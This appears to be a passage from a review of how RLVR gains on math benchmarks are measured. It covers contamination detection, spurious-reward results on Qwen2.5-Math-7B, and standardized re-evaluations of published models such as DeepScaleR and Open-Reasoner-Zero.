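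Wang and colleagues studied this effect with ten detection methods. They had leaked half of each benchmark themselves, so they knew which problems the model had seen. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen seen problem as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 50% for guessing. With only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems from one AIME exam, an AUROC has a standard error of about 11 points, so the averages over six benchmarks are more informative.

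Many detectors rely on the fact that a model usually assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. The simplest, Loss, measures this probability directly. Its average AUROC on the contaminated Qwen model fell from 75.5% to 61.3% after a short GRPO run on clean problems, and was close to guessing after 156 steps. LiRA, the best detector, also compares the model with a reference model and requires knowledge of what kind of data the developers used. Its AUROC fell from 89.1% to 80.1% after the short run. The contaminated model still benefited from the leak after GRPO, scoring 5.0 points higher than the model trained only on clean data.

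More fine-tuning on clean data didn't hide the leak, so the cause is specific to GRPO. Wang and colleagues traced it to the clipping rule, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Without it, the AUROC of Loss fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. They argue that clipping mostly blocks the influence of unusual correct solutions, which are more common on unseen problems, and that the model then becomes more confident in its ordinary solutions until those problems look as familiar as the ones it has seen. Many RLVR algorithms use a similar rule, so a developer could hide a leak unintentionally.

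Detection was even harder when the leaked problems came at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took four models that already reasoned well and fine-tuned them only on leaked problems with full solutions. The 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's average score rose from 59.8% to 69.2%, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 62.8% to 77.8%. LiRA's average AUROC on the four models was between 52% and 66%. A detector based on the exact-match test by Wu and colleagues scored between 50% and 57%, probably because fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce solutions, not to recite the questions.

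Training on the leaked half made the models more confident on the unseen half too, so the difference that detectors look for mostly disappeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned how to solve this kind of problem instead of memorizing particular texts. If so, part of the increase was real learning, but from a source that other models in the comparison didn't have.

### New contests and generated problems

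Since detection is unreliable, it is safer to use problems the model can't have seen. One option is a private benchmark such as FrontierMath, which keeps almost all its problems unpublished. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't check the results of such benchmarks and that some companies may have access while others don't. FrontierMath is also far too hard for the small models in most RLVR papers.

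MathArena instead tests models on new contests within hours or days of the event, too soon for developers to have trained on them. The main weakness is that few contests are suitable. The four final-answer contests it used in 2025 had 130 problems in total. With 32 answers per problem and the same noise as in the earlier worked example, 130 problems would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 8.6 points to 4.1, which is still larger than the gains most new methods claim. New contests can also contain near-copies of old problems.

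A contest's problems are also certain to be new only to models trained before it took place. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but models trained since then may have seen it. Researchers comparing training methods can avoid this problem by starting from an older base model, since they don't need the latest one. They must also check that their training problems predate the contest, because a dataset compiled in 2026 can include AIME 2025 problems and expose a 2024 model to them. Once a contest becomes a standard benchmark, researchers also start choosing settings based on their scores on it.

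A program can generate as many new problems as researchers want. Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, which takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and combines them at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The expressions have one to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. The set is large enough to detect small differences, and its difficulty is easy to adjust. Wu and colleagues used it to train models with correct and random rewards on problems that could not have leaked.

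Generated problems avoid leaks but test a much narrower skill. A RandomCalculation problem specifies the operations to carry out, whereas the hard part of an AIME problem is usually working out what to calculate. A training method could make a model more accurate at long arithmetic without helping it find the idea behind a geometry problem, or the reverse.

Changing the numbers or details in real contest problems keeps more of the original challenge. But Balunovic and colleagues point out that the altered problems need the same reasoning as the originals, so a model that has memorized the original solution still has an advantage. The GSM-Symbolic results also showed that many variants of one problem add much less information than the same number of separate problems.

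## Why random rewards appeared to improve reasoning

A well-known 2025 result involves nearly all of these problems. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned rewards by coin toss, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose sharply.

### The experiments

Shao and colleagues also tried rewards that were wrong on purpose. They had the untrained model answer each training problem 64 times and took the most common answer as the label. They then kept only the problems where this label was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving it again. The gains over the untrained model were:

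| Reward during training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For correct answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| For incorrect labels | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| At random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| For any boxed answer | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Each AIME score is an average over eight answers per problem. In the earlier worked example, a difference measured this way has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so noise is unlikely to explain gains of 10 points. On the newer AIME 2025, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

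Chandak and colleagues showed that the starting score on MATH-500 was too low, which explains much of the size of these gains but not how training on random rewards could change the score at all. Most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, but that isn't a sufficient explanation. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so it penalizes the answers that get no reward. Because the rewards are random, most of the penalized answers are right too, and the two effects should cancel.

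The result also depended on the model. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or got worse with random or incorrect rewards.

### Python without a computer

Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its responses. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained code, although the model could not run the code and wrote out the supposed results itself. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of responses contained code.

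If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points, or a little under half of the actual 21.4-point gain. This calculation may overstate the shift's effect, because the model might use code mainly on problems that are easier for it.

Making every response begin with a promise to use Python avoids that objection. This raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, and it had also helped the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Writing more code clearly helps this Qwen model, but it is useless or harmful for models that do it badly.

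Code can't be the whole explanation, though. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python. The reward for boxed answers then stopped helping, as their account predicts, but training on incorrect labels still helped as much as before on MATH-500. Rewarding the model for not repeating itself also raised its scores, so code was one of several habits that training could strengthen.

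### A bandit with two equal arms

In their revised abstract, Shao and colleagues give GRPO's clipping rule as the main reason random rewards strengthen these habits. GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of answers. Once those updates have raised a token's probability by more than 20% of its starting value, further reward for that token has no effect. Further penalties likewise have no effect once the probability has fallen by more than 20%.

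A token that starts at 85% probability has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. A token that starts at 2% hits its limit at 2.4%. Likely tokens therefore have much more room to rise.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect in a two-armed bandit, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a reward. Both options gave the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards the option the initial policy favoured, while REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm without clipping, did not.

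Suppose the policy chooses arm A 80% of the time and arm B 20%, and a coin toss decides whether each choice earns a reward of 1 or 0. REINFORCE adjusts the log-odds of A, which start at log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A rewarded choice of A raises them by 0.2 times the step size, and a rewarded choice of B lowers them by 0.8 times the step size. The policy chooses A four times as often, so the average increase and decrease are proportional to 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8, which cancel.

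Now suppose GRPO draws one choice of each arm, and only one earns a reward. The advantages are +1 and −1. With a step size that moves the log-odds by 0.25 in the first update, two updates from the same pair give:

| Probability of choosing A | If A got the reward | If B got the reward | Average log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 80.0% | 1.39 |
| After one update | 83.7% | 75.7% | 1.39 |
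| After two updates | 86.4% | 74.6% | 1.46 |

The first update is symmetrical. If B got the reward, its probability has risen to 24.3%, above its limit of 24%, so GRPO ignores that reward in the second update and only the small effect of A's penalty remains. If A got the reward, B's probability has fallen to 16.3%, still above its lower limit of 16%, so the second update is almost as large as the first. Over the two updates, rewarding A therefore changes the probabilities more than rewarding B does. If the steps are too small to reach the limits, clipping has no effect.

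The bandit shows that an algorithm can strengthen existing preferences even when rewards contain no information. It has no mathematics to memorize, so this drift doesn't require memorization. But it can't show whether the drift is large enough to matter in a language model, or whether the choices the model already favours are good ones.

### Three groups, three results

Tests on the language model itself give conflicting results. Shao and colleagues found consistent gains from random rewards across several training runs with clipping, and no reliable gain without it. But in two of their three ways of avoiding clipping, the model received only an eighth as many updates, which could also explain why its score barely changed. In the third, they removed clipping directly, and results varied widely between runs, with some still reaching high scores.

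Oertell and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH collection with random rewards. RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms without GRPO's clipping, left its performance roughly unchanged. GRPO improved it with one random seed and worsened it with another.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite of the original result. In their runs, random rewards often improved the model when clipping was off, and scores could fall when it was on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that, at their settings, the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

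That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs. With random rewards, the ordinary part points in random directions, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A clipping effect one-seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would match that total after 17², or 289, updates.

The direct experiments are harder to reconcile. They used different prompts and training software, which may matter, but the simplest reading is that random rewards can substantially raise or lower this model's score. If so, a single run that gains 20 points is poor evidence of a systematic effect. The runs by Shao and colleagues are still evidence of such an effect under their own settings, but clipping is not an established cause of the gain.

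### Arithmetic that nobody had seen

Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO strengthened the model's habit of recalling memorized answers. Their partial-prompt test had shown that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized much of MATH-500. To rule out memorization, they trained the model on RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems they generated. They used 700 problems for training and 300 for testing at each of two lengths, five and ten steps.

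With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and incorrect labels gave unstable results. They produced at most small gains on the five-step problems, and those gains faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding bad answers and penalizing good ones made performance collapse.

This is good evidence that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general. Wu and colleagues also argue that it rules out Qwen's strong mathematical skill as the explanation, because that skill should have helped on the new problems too. But the generated arithmetic tests a narrower skill than contest problems do, so switching to it removed both the chance of memorization and the kind of problem on which the effect originally appeared.

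The rewards differed in another way. Exact decimal answers are so hard to hit that a right-or-wrong reward made training unstable, so the correct reward was graded:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(error / size of the true answer, 1)

If the true answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 150 earns 0.25. The random reward was still 0 or 1. Correct rewards therefore carried more detailed information than in ordinary RLVR, which makes the arithmetic comparison less like the one on MATH-500.

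Wu and colleagues connect their result to clipping. In the ten-step problems, the model typically gave its tokens a probability of about 50%, so the clipping limits were 40% and 60%, which favored neither increases nor decreases in probability. The model was much more confident on MATH-500. That confidence could come from memorization or from the problems being easy for the model.

The wording of responses before and after training overlapped more on MATH-500 than on ten-step arithmetic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with random rewards was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on arithmetic. With correct rewards it was 0.56 and 0.19. The overlap depended much more on the test than on the reward, and the same pattern would appear whether a model recalled an answer or reused a familiar method.

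### Looking for memorized answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization in the trained model's internal activity. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problem and answer. On LiveMathBench, a newer test without signs of leakage, perplexity stayed high. For Llama, both measures rose.

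Yan and colleagues then copied activity from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain carried over. Copying the feed-forward parts of a layer, which researchers think store much of a model's factual knowledge, recovered more of the gain than copying attention. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and later layers adapt to it. By scaling selected neurons up or down, they could strengthen or weaken the gains on tests they considered contaminated.

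The scaling experiment is the most useful part because it changes the model instead of only observing it, and it shows that these neurons contribute to the gains. Whether they store answers is less certain, because the study treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions where the model had started using Python or had merely put a correct answer in a box.

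The choice of tests raises a similar doubt. Yan and colleagues studied contamination on MATH-500 and Minerva Math because those scores changed most, but the partial-prompt test had found almost no memorized text for Minerva Math. The large gain on that test suggests that something besides memorized text was involved. LiveMathBench scores also rose slightly, and the gains came on the same questions whether rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues themselves attribute these gains to better formatting or existing skills.

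### Models that were already good at the task

*Mirage or Method?* (Haoze Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including the claim that rewards needn't be accurate. It found that such effects appeared mainly where the base model was already strong on the task. Training with correct rewards also worked on tasks where the model was weak.

This would explain why random rewards did little on AIME 2025 and ten-step arithmetic, even if MATH-500 had not leaked. But a model that has memorized a test also scores well on it, so a high score before training doesn't show whether the model can solve the problems or has memorized them. Telling the two apart would require new word problems that are as easy for the model as those in MATH-500.

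Chen and colleagues also link the effect to the model's initial strength and report it outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Without clipping, random rewards raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. This model also improved with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not, although its training data may also have included the test problems.

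They conclude that contamination doesn't account for the gains. The smaller Qwen model's failure suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce them. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B's gain doesn't show that models can improve without contamination, because Chen and colleagues say the models behind it also showed signs of having seen MATH-500. Its starting score is also suspiciously low, since DeepSeek reported 89.1% for it on the same benchmark. Part of the gain may therefore come from shorter or better formatted answers that fit within the token limit.

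Their mathematical argument has a gap. In a group of G answers, n of them correct, they calculate how much credit correct answers lose when rewards are random:

average loss = n × (G − n) / G

The loss is 3 whether 12 or 4 of the 16 answers are correct, so the formula gives the stronger model no advantage. Accurate rewards would have given exactly 3 in credit, so random rewards leave an average of zero. The formula can help explain why training fluctuates less when nearly all answers are right, but not why scores should rise.

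### Wrong labels that were right

The result with incorrect labels had a simpler problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that many of the original study's "incorrect" labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the grader had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Using language models and manual checks, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

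After training on these incorrect labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, compared with a gap of 5.0 points in the original study. The incorrect labels did no better than rewards for any boxed answer. This supports one explanation Shao and colleagues suggested, that incorrect labels work partly by teaching the format, since an answer must be readable to match any label.

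Mislabelled data probably explains only part of the difference between the two studies. When Zhu and Kang mixed correct and wrong labels, 10% wrong labels lowered the score by 1.5 points and 100% lowered it by 9.8. If the score falls linearly between those two levels, removing the last 16.4% of correct labels should lower it by about 1.5 points, not 4. Different training settings or chance could account for the rest.

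Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid. That is fair for the claim that training tolerates completely wrong labels with little loss, but their experiment doesn't test coin-toss rewards. They tried random labels, using a random number as the answer to each problem, and the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. A coin toss rewards right and wrong answers equally often, whereas random labels give nearly every answer zero and reward only the few that happen to match a wrong number.

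### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. Clipping, or luck in a single run, could push the model towards responses it was already likely to produce. Those responses might contain Python, a boxed answer or a memorized solution, each of which can raise the score on MATH-500. An unsuitable prompt lowers the starting score, which leaves more room for any of these to raise it. Memorization and code can also occur in the same response, since a model may have memorized a solution written in Python.

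The explanations conflict if any one of them is taken as the only cause. Memorization can't be the only cause if forcing the model to begin its answers with Python adds 15 points, unless that opening also helps the model recall solutions. Clipping can't be the only cause if random rewards also work without it. The evidence best supports the view that existing habits and memorized material both contributed to the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it is weakest on how much each contributed.

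Testing several model families shows whether a result generalizes, even when its cause is unknown. Shao and colleagues applied two published methods to other models, one that trains on the model's own majority answers to the test questions and one that trains on a single example. Both consistently helped Qwen models but, with few exceptions, didn't help others. Correct rewards did improve OLMo2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct in the main experiments, so those models could learn from this kind of training.

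Comparing Qwen with Llama can't by itself identify the cause, because the two model families differ in training data, use of code, response to prompts and initial ability. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math aren't independent tests either, since they learned from the same data and probably picked up the same useful habits and leaked benchmark problems.

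## Which reported gains survived re-evaluation

Many RLVR papers release their trained models, so other researchers can test them all with the same prompts, settings and grader. This removes most differences in measurement, but it can't show whether a second training run would have produced an equally good model.

### Small models tested again

Hochlehnert and colleagues published the best-known re-evaluation in 2025. They used one software stack and one type of GPU, and ran each model ten times on the AIME and AMC tests and three times on the larger sets. They tuned the sampling settings for each model and allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, or 4,096 for the Qwen2.5-Math models. Nine of the models came from further reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Six of them scored as follows:

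| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | AIME 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7% | | 22.3% | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | +0.2 | 21.3% | −1.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | +1.0 | 24.7% | +2.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | +3.3 | 24.0% | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | +6.0 | 24.0% | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | +7.6 | 27.0% | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | +8.3 | 30.3% | +8.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for STILL-3 or the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. They described the gains of II-Thought and FastCuRL as modest and unconfirmed on AIME 2025, and considered only DeepScaleR's improvement robust. The two L1 models also failed to beat the starting model, but their developers had trained them mainly to give shorter answers.

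### Whether six points is significant

STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is larger than this verdict suggests. Single runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points for the starting model and 5.5 for STILL-3, so the difference between their ten-run averages has this standard error:

√((4.8² + 5.5²) / 10) = 2.3 points

The gain of 6.0 points is 2.6 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.02. Hochlehnert and colleagues probably reached a different verdict because they compared the gain with the spread of single runs. Their main figure sets the trained models' average scores against the range of individual runs of R1-Distill. That range shows what to expect from running the test once, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. Judged by single runs, even DeepScaleR's gain would not be significant on AIME 2024:

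| Gain on AIME 2024 divided by | STILL-3 | FastCuRL | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the difference between two single runs | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Standard error of the ten-run averages | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| The same, plus error from the choice of problems | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The second row applies to claims about these thirty problems, and the third to claims about problems like them. The third row is only approximate because it uses the problem-selection error of 2.7 points from the earlier worked example. By the third row, STILL-3's gain isn't significant and the other two are barely significant.

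The p-values also need correcting for multiple comparisons, because nine models are compared with the same starting model. Multiplying the p-values in the second row by nine gives about 0.16 for STILL-3, 0.05 for DeepScaleR and 0.01 for FastCuRL. The evidence on AIME 2024 is therefore slightly stronger for FastCuRL than for DeepScaleR, because FastCuRL's runs varied less. DeepScaleR stands out because of AIME 2025, where its gain is 3.7 standard errors, compared with 2.3 for FastCuRL.

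Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that most of these models show no meaningful improvement, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant improvement. With ten runs per model, the minimum detectable effect is about 6.5 points even on a fixed set of problems. The 95% interval for Open-RS1's gain runs from −4.6 to +5.0 points, which rules out the 10-point gain its developers reported but not a gain of 3 or 4 points.

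A second re-evaluation, by Tu and colleagues, averaged more answers per problem (32), which reduces the standard error of a difference between two of these models to about 1.3 points. R1-Distill scored 31.2% on AIME 2024 and 24.1% on AIME 2025. STILL-3 led it by only 0.3 and 0.9 points, so its earlier 6-point gain was probably mostly luck. DeepScaleR led R1-Distill by 7.4 and 6.5 points. The three Open-RS models averaged about 49.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for R1-Distill, which is much better evidence that their training achieved little.

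DeepScaleR's gain seems to come largely from solving the same problems more reliably. In a separate comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it led R1-Distill on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points at pass@1 but only 0.2 at pass@10. On AMC, it led by 6.1 points at pass@1 and trailed by 1.7 at pass@10. The researchers see no sign that training made answers less varied, and write that pass@k fell only where pass@1 also fell. DeepScaleR's AMC result contradicts that claim about pass@k, as does II-Thought's result on AIME 2024, where pass@1 rose by 2.5 points and pass@10 fell by 3.6. However, drops of this size could be noise.

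### Reported and standardized scores

Tu and colleagues also compared their measurements with the scores that developers had published. Six of the seven published AIME 2024 scores were higher:

| Model | Published | Standardized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% | +15.8 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% | +7.9 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6% | 66.5% | +6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% | +4.6 |
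| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 48.1% | 45.6% | +2.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% | +1.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% | −1.6 |

The smallest differences between reported and re-evaluated scores are not concerning. AceReason's 1.3-point difference is within the noise expected when comparing averages over 64 and 32 answers, and DAPO scored slightly higher than reported.

Open-RS3's published score is exactly 14 of 30 problems, a whole number, as a single run would give. The score is more than three standard deviations above the model's average, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain it by itself. Choosing the best of many checkpoints would make such a score less surprising.

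On other tests, some reported scores were too low. On AMC, the Nemotron model scored 6.4 points higher than its developers had reported, and Polaris scored 4.6 points higher. Nemotron also scored 4.3 points higher than reported on OlympiadBench, but 8.7 lower on Minerva Math. Tu and colleagues warn that some published scores use different measures or decoding settings, and they treat the table as evidence of how sensitive scores are to the test setup. The table doesn't show that anyone exaggerated on purpose. An inflated score can also accompany a real gain, as it did for DeepScaleR.

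Longer training produced larger gains than DeepScaleR's. The Nemotron model came from ProRL, which also started from the small R1-Distill model and used about 16,000 GPU-hours. In the standardized tests, Nemotron's first version beat R1-Distill by 14.5 points on AIME 2024 and 9.8 on AIME 2025. The second version gained another 6.2 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, so the improvement on the older exam may not extend to new problems. Among 7-billion-parameter models, Skywork-OR1 beat R1-Distill by 13.7 points on AIME 2024 and 12.2 on AIME 2025.

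*JustRL* (2025) reports an even larger gain with a simple recipe: one long stage of training with fixed settings. Over 4,000 steps, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's score on AIME 2024 from 28% to 58% (avg@32). These later results show that reinforcement learning can improve distilled models a great deal, though it was reasonable for Hochlehnert and colleagues to write early in 2025 that the field lacked a reliable recipe for doing so.

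### Training from base models

Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect on models that hadn't already learned from R1's solutions. In the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the gains of 7-billion-parameter models over their base models were:

| Trained model | Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.0 | +2.0 | +12.6 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
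| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −5.0 | +2.0 | +18.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | +10.7 | +4.3 | +13.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | Qwen2.5-7B | +9.0 | +7.3 | +12.5 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero is the strongest example of reported gains that survived re-evaluation. It gained about 16 points on both AIME exams and beat Qwen's instruction-tuned model on five of six benchmarks. It was 3.3 points behind on Minerva Math, according to the table in Hochlehnert and colleagues' paper, although they write that it won on all six.

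They also conclude that instruction tuning remains better than reinforcement learning, with Open-Reasoner-Zero as the exception, but the results are more mixed. Oat-Zero and LIMR beat the instruction-tuned math model by more than 12 points on AIME 2024, though not on AIME 2025 or MATH-500. Qwen also used reinforcement learning to make that instruction-tuned model, so it doesn't represent instruction tuning alone.

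Gains over a base model are hard to interpret because a poor prompt can lower the base model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to remove this problem by training every model briefly before the test. Each model first trains on one problem with a known answer, then on the test questions without the answer key. In the second stage, it receives a reward whenever its answer matches the majority of its 32 answers.

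In the developers' published results, models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the original model. That gap nearly vanished once the original model received the extra training. R1-Distill kept its lead, even though a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer probably lowered its score. The extra training also raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's MATH-500 score from 0.6% to 40.5%, and the lead of the version trained with Oat-Zero's method shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8.

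Training on the test questions might only fit the model to those questions, so Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

One re-evaluation concludes that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But its procedure is also reinforcement learning, so the base model in the final comparison has been trained too. The experiment shows that training on only one labelled example achieves about as much as most of the published recipes. It doesn't show that those recipes achieved nothing, or that the base model could have reached the same score with a better prompt.

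### Fine-tuning compared with RLVR

The largest gains in the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.3% on AIME 2025. OpenThinker, trained from that model on R1's solutions, scored 30.5% and 26.0%, and its successor, OpenThinker2, scored 53.0% and 41.0%. s1.1, trained on only 1,000 examples, gained 6.7 and 13.7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning improves models more reliably than reinforcement learning and that its gains carry over better to new tests.

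This is good advice for someone who wants a strong small model and has access to a much stronger one. The comparison is weaker evidence about the two training methods, because the fine-tuned models learned from a far more capable model's solutions, while the reinforcement-learning models learned only from their own attempts and whether each was right. Most of the models compared also had different starting models, and the Qwen2.5-Math models had an eighth of the token limit. A fairer experiment would apply both methods to the same starting model with equal compute, including the compute used to produce the teacher's solutions.

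The table also wrongly lists Eurus-2 PRIME among the fine-tuned models. Its developers used reinforcement learning, as the title of their paper, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, indicates. The model beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all six benchmarks.

Fine-tuning can also produce uneven results. OpenThinker2 did much better than OpenThinker on AIME but scored 6.7 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.7 points lower on OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its developers chose training data that favoured the benchmarks they reported.

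### Gains that disappeared the following year

Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning makes models overfit, since the trained models scored much lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. But the starting models also scored lower on AIME 2025, by 12.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13.3 for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Most of the drop may therefore have occurred because AIME 2025 was harder for these models or because they had seen more of the older exam.

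Subtracting the starting model's score on each exam gives a better test. LIMR's score fell by 22.9 points from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025, and the base model's drop accounts for 12.0 of those points. The other 10.9 come from the change in LIMR's score relative to the base model, from a gain of 10.0 points to a loss of 0.9. Oat-Zero's gain shrank by 7.2 points. DeepScaleR's gain hardly changed, going from 8.3 points to 8.0, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's also stayed nearly the same.

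The 10.9-point difference between LIMR's score changes on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is nearly five standard errors if only the uncertainty from answer sampling is counted. It is about 2.4 if the uncertainty from the exams having different problems is also included. AIME 2025 is also harder, which makes points harder to gain. On AIME 2024, LIMR's training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.7. The same factor would have raised the base model's score on AIME 2025 from 8.7% to 13.9%, a gain of 5.2 points instead of 10. LIMR scored 7.8%, well short of that.

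Tu and colleagues found the same pattern for Oat-Zero, which gained 11.1 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025 in their tests. LIMR and Oat-Zero both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could answer some AIME 2024 problems after seeing less than half of their text. Training may have made the model better at recalling those problems. Developers may also have chosen checkpoints or settings by their AIME 2024 scores. Under either explanation, the AIME 2024 gain would be a poor guide to performance on new problems, but neither is a general property of reinforcement learning. SimpleRL-Zoo, trained from the same base model, gained 2.0 points on each exam.

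### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether common benchmarks can still measure how well a trained model handles new problems. They trained one model on a benchmark's training problems and another, which they call the oracle, directly on its test problems. They then tested both on the test problems and calculated the Oracle Performance Gap:

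gap = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

A large gap means that seeing the test in advance helps a lot. For models trained with GRPO, the gap was close to zero:

| Benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
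| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

The gaps were similarly small with DAPO, with a Llama model and on three other benchmarks outside mathematics. For supervised fine-tuning, the gaps were much larger, up to 36%.

Chen and colleagues infer that these benchmarks can't distinguish real generalization from fitting the data. A simpler interpretation is that GRPO memorizes poorly, which would fit the earlier finding that deliberate leaks during reinforcement learning had little effect. A small gap may therefore mean that almost everything the model learned from the training problems carried over to the test.

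The amount of training data hardly mattered on MATH either. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.6% with a tenth of the training set and 74.0% with all of it. GRPO seems to bring out about a five-point improvement largely regardless of which problems the model trains on. If other algorithms bring out the same improvement, it will be hard to rank them on such a benchmark.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative because fine-tuning damaged these models. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 68.8% to 42.0% on MATH after fine-tuning on the training set's worked solutions. The HeadQA oracle scores in the fine-tuning table also match the untrained models' scores to two decimals at both model sizes, which looks like a copying error.

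Chen and colleagues added three stress tests. In the first, they trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH. The models had nearly the same average score across all levels, but those trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones, while those trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones. Similar averages can therefore hide a difference that would matter on a test like AIME.

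In the second, they trained a model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on five groups of 80 problems, ordered by how much their text differed from the training problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain fell steadily from 7.3 points on the most similar group to 1.3 on the fourth, and the model lost 2.5 points on the fifth. That loss is two problems and could be chance. The steady decline is more convincing, and it also appeared in a 3-billion-parameter model.

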